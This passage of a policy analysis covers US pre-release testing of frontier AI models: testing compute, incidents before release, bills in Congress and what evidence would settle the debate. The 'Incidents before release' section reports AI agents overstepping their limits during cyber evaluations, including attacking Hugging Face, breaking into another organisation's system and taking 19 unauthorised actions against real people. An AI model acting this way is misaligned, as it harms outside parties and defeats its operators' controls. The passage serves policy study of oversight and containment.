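Elicitation may also need more computing power than a government has. OpenAI said it had used 700,000 GPU hours (hours of work by specialised AI chips) to attack its own systems and find weaknesses before it launched GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). A government would need about 970 chips running day and night to match that in 30 days. OpenAI also planned two more weeks of testing by people. This work concerned OpenAI's defences more than the model's abilities, so a capability test might need less computing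 power, but the figure gives some idea of how much testing a well-funded developer thinks is worthwhile.

The review could also slow developers' own research. According to Axios, the framework would limit employees' access to a model during the 30 days and require detailed logs of who used it. A company that wanted to use its new model for research during that time would have a reason to offer fewer days or none.

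### Incidents before release

A review that starts shortly before release is too late for some dangers, because developers use and test their models long before releasing them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability. One of the models involved was unreleased. Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers later traced the behaviour back to early May, about two months before the attack. A review tied to the model's release might not have begun by then.

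Other developers disclosed similar incidents, including Anthropic, which eventually reported four. On 5 August Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had reached the internet during a cyber evaluation and broken into another organisation's system, according to a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026). The private evaluator Irregular had misconfigured the test.

Government testers had trouble too. UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cyber evaluations in July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute said the actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. The actions happened without any member of the public using a model. They are also a reason not to rush setting up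 a test to meet a deadline.

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that breach their operators' controls, according to National Law Review. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies advise organisations to shut down the affected agents, restart them only after checking that containment works, and share details of incidents and near misses with CAISI and the NSA.

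The August framework had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, sources told Axios. Officials could add one. They could also inspect a developer's containment before the developer runs its first high-risk test of a new model. An inspection would be quicker than a full capability evaluation and would address the danger these incidents revealed. Officials would still need to evaluate the model's capabilities before release to learn what a malicious user could do with it.

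### Bills in Congress

By the start of December 2026, Congress had not made testing compulsory. The table lists the main proposals on testing, on CAISI's legal status and on emergency powers.

| Proposal | Main effect | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Developers must give the NSA access before release | Introduced on 10 November and referred to two House committees |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers must report incidents and have independent audits; the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model in an emergency | Introduced in the House; a sponsor is rewriting it |
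| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies must be able to shut down their systems; Homeland Security can order them to | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI gets a basis in law | Considered by a House committee in June |
| SAFE AI Act | NIST leads a process to test and verify models | Proposed by Senator Mark Warner in July |
| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework | The federal government gets a role in testing | Principles published on 7 October |
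| Anthropic's draft bill | Large developers must test models and admit outside evaluators | Shared privately with members of Congress |

The American AI Security Act, sponsored by Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, most directly addresses the problem of developers refusing access. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a model for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. It would also review models after substantial changes. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, but could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The deadline limits the delay companies fear, but an understaffed agency could miss it and allow a dangerous model to be released.

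The FRONTIER Act would do more about incidents before release. An emergency order could suspend a model's development or internal use as well as its release if the Commerce Secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wrote the bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte, wants a civilian agency to oversee AI. She published an outline of changes on 19 November, but Obernolte had not agreed to them by the end of the month.

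Sponsors introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. But as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the bill might not have applied to that attack, because it covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured tests.

Anthropic's draft would make testing compulsory but restrict the government's power to act on the results. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No other federal agency could suspend a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). This would protect developers from sudden orders like the one Anthropic received in June, but officials would have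 to convince a judge of an extreme danger, possibly with classified evidence.

Any bill that doesn't pass by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If all members voted, overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. A compulsory testing law would therefore need either Trump's agreement or many Republican votes.

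### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The clearest evidence for the critics would be a developer refusing to give the government access, particularly if it released the model anyway and testers then found a serious danger. Meta's slow negotiations in June don't amount to a refusal. Supporters would have a stronger case if several developers submitted models that had produced alarming results in internal tests, even though the government had no obvious way to punish them for refusing.

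If testers discovered an ability only after a model's release, that would help to show whether 30 days of access is enough. If they had the model for the full 30 days and still missed the ability, they probably needed more time or better methods. If they received the model only a week before release, the miss would be due more to the terms of access.

A blocked or delayed release would show that testing affects decisions if the test came before the decision. It isn't clear that this happened with the June restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. If a developer postponed a profitable launch because of a government finding, that would be good evidence that voluntary testing can work.

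On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices, and the company called the suit unfair, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the case goes ahead, internal records disclosed in court could show what OpenAI's testers knew before particular releases.

The government could provide better evidence without revealing secrets. Each year it could publish, without naming companies, how many developers it asked for access, how many refused, how many days it had with each model, and how many serious findings it made before and after release. If the figures showed refusals or repeated late findings, Congress would know whether to require access, allow more time or pay for more testers.
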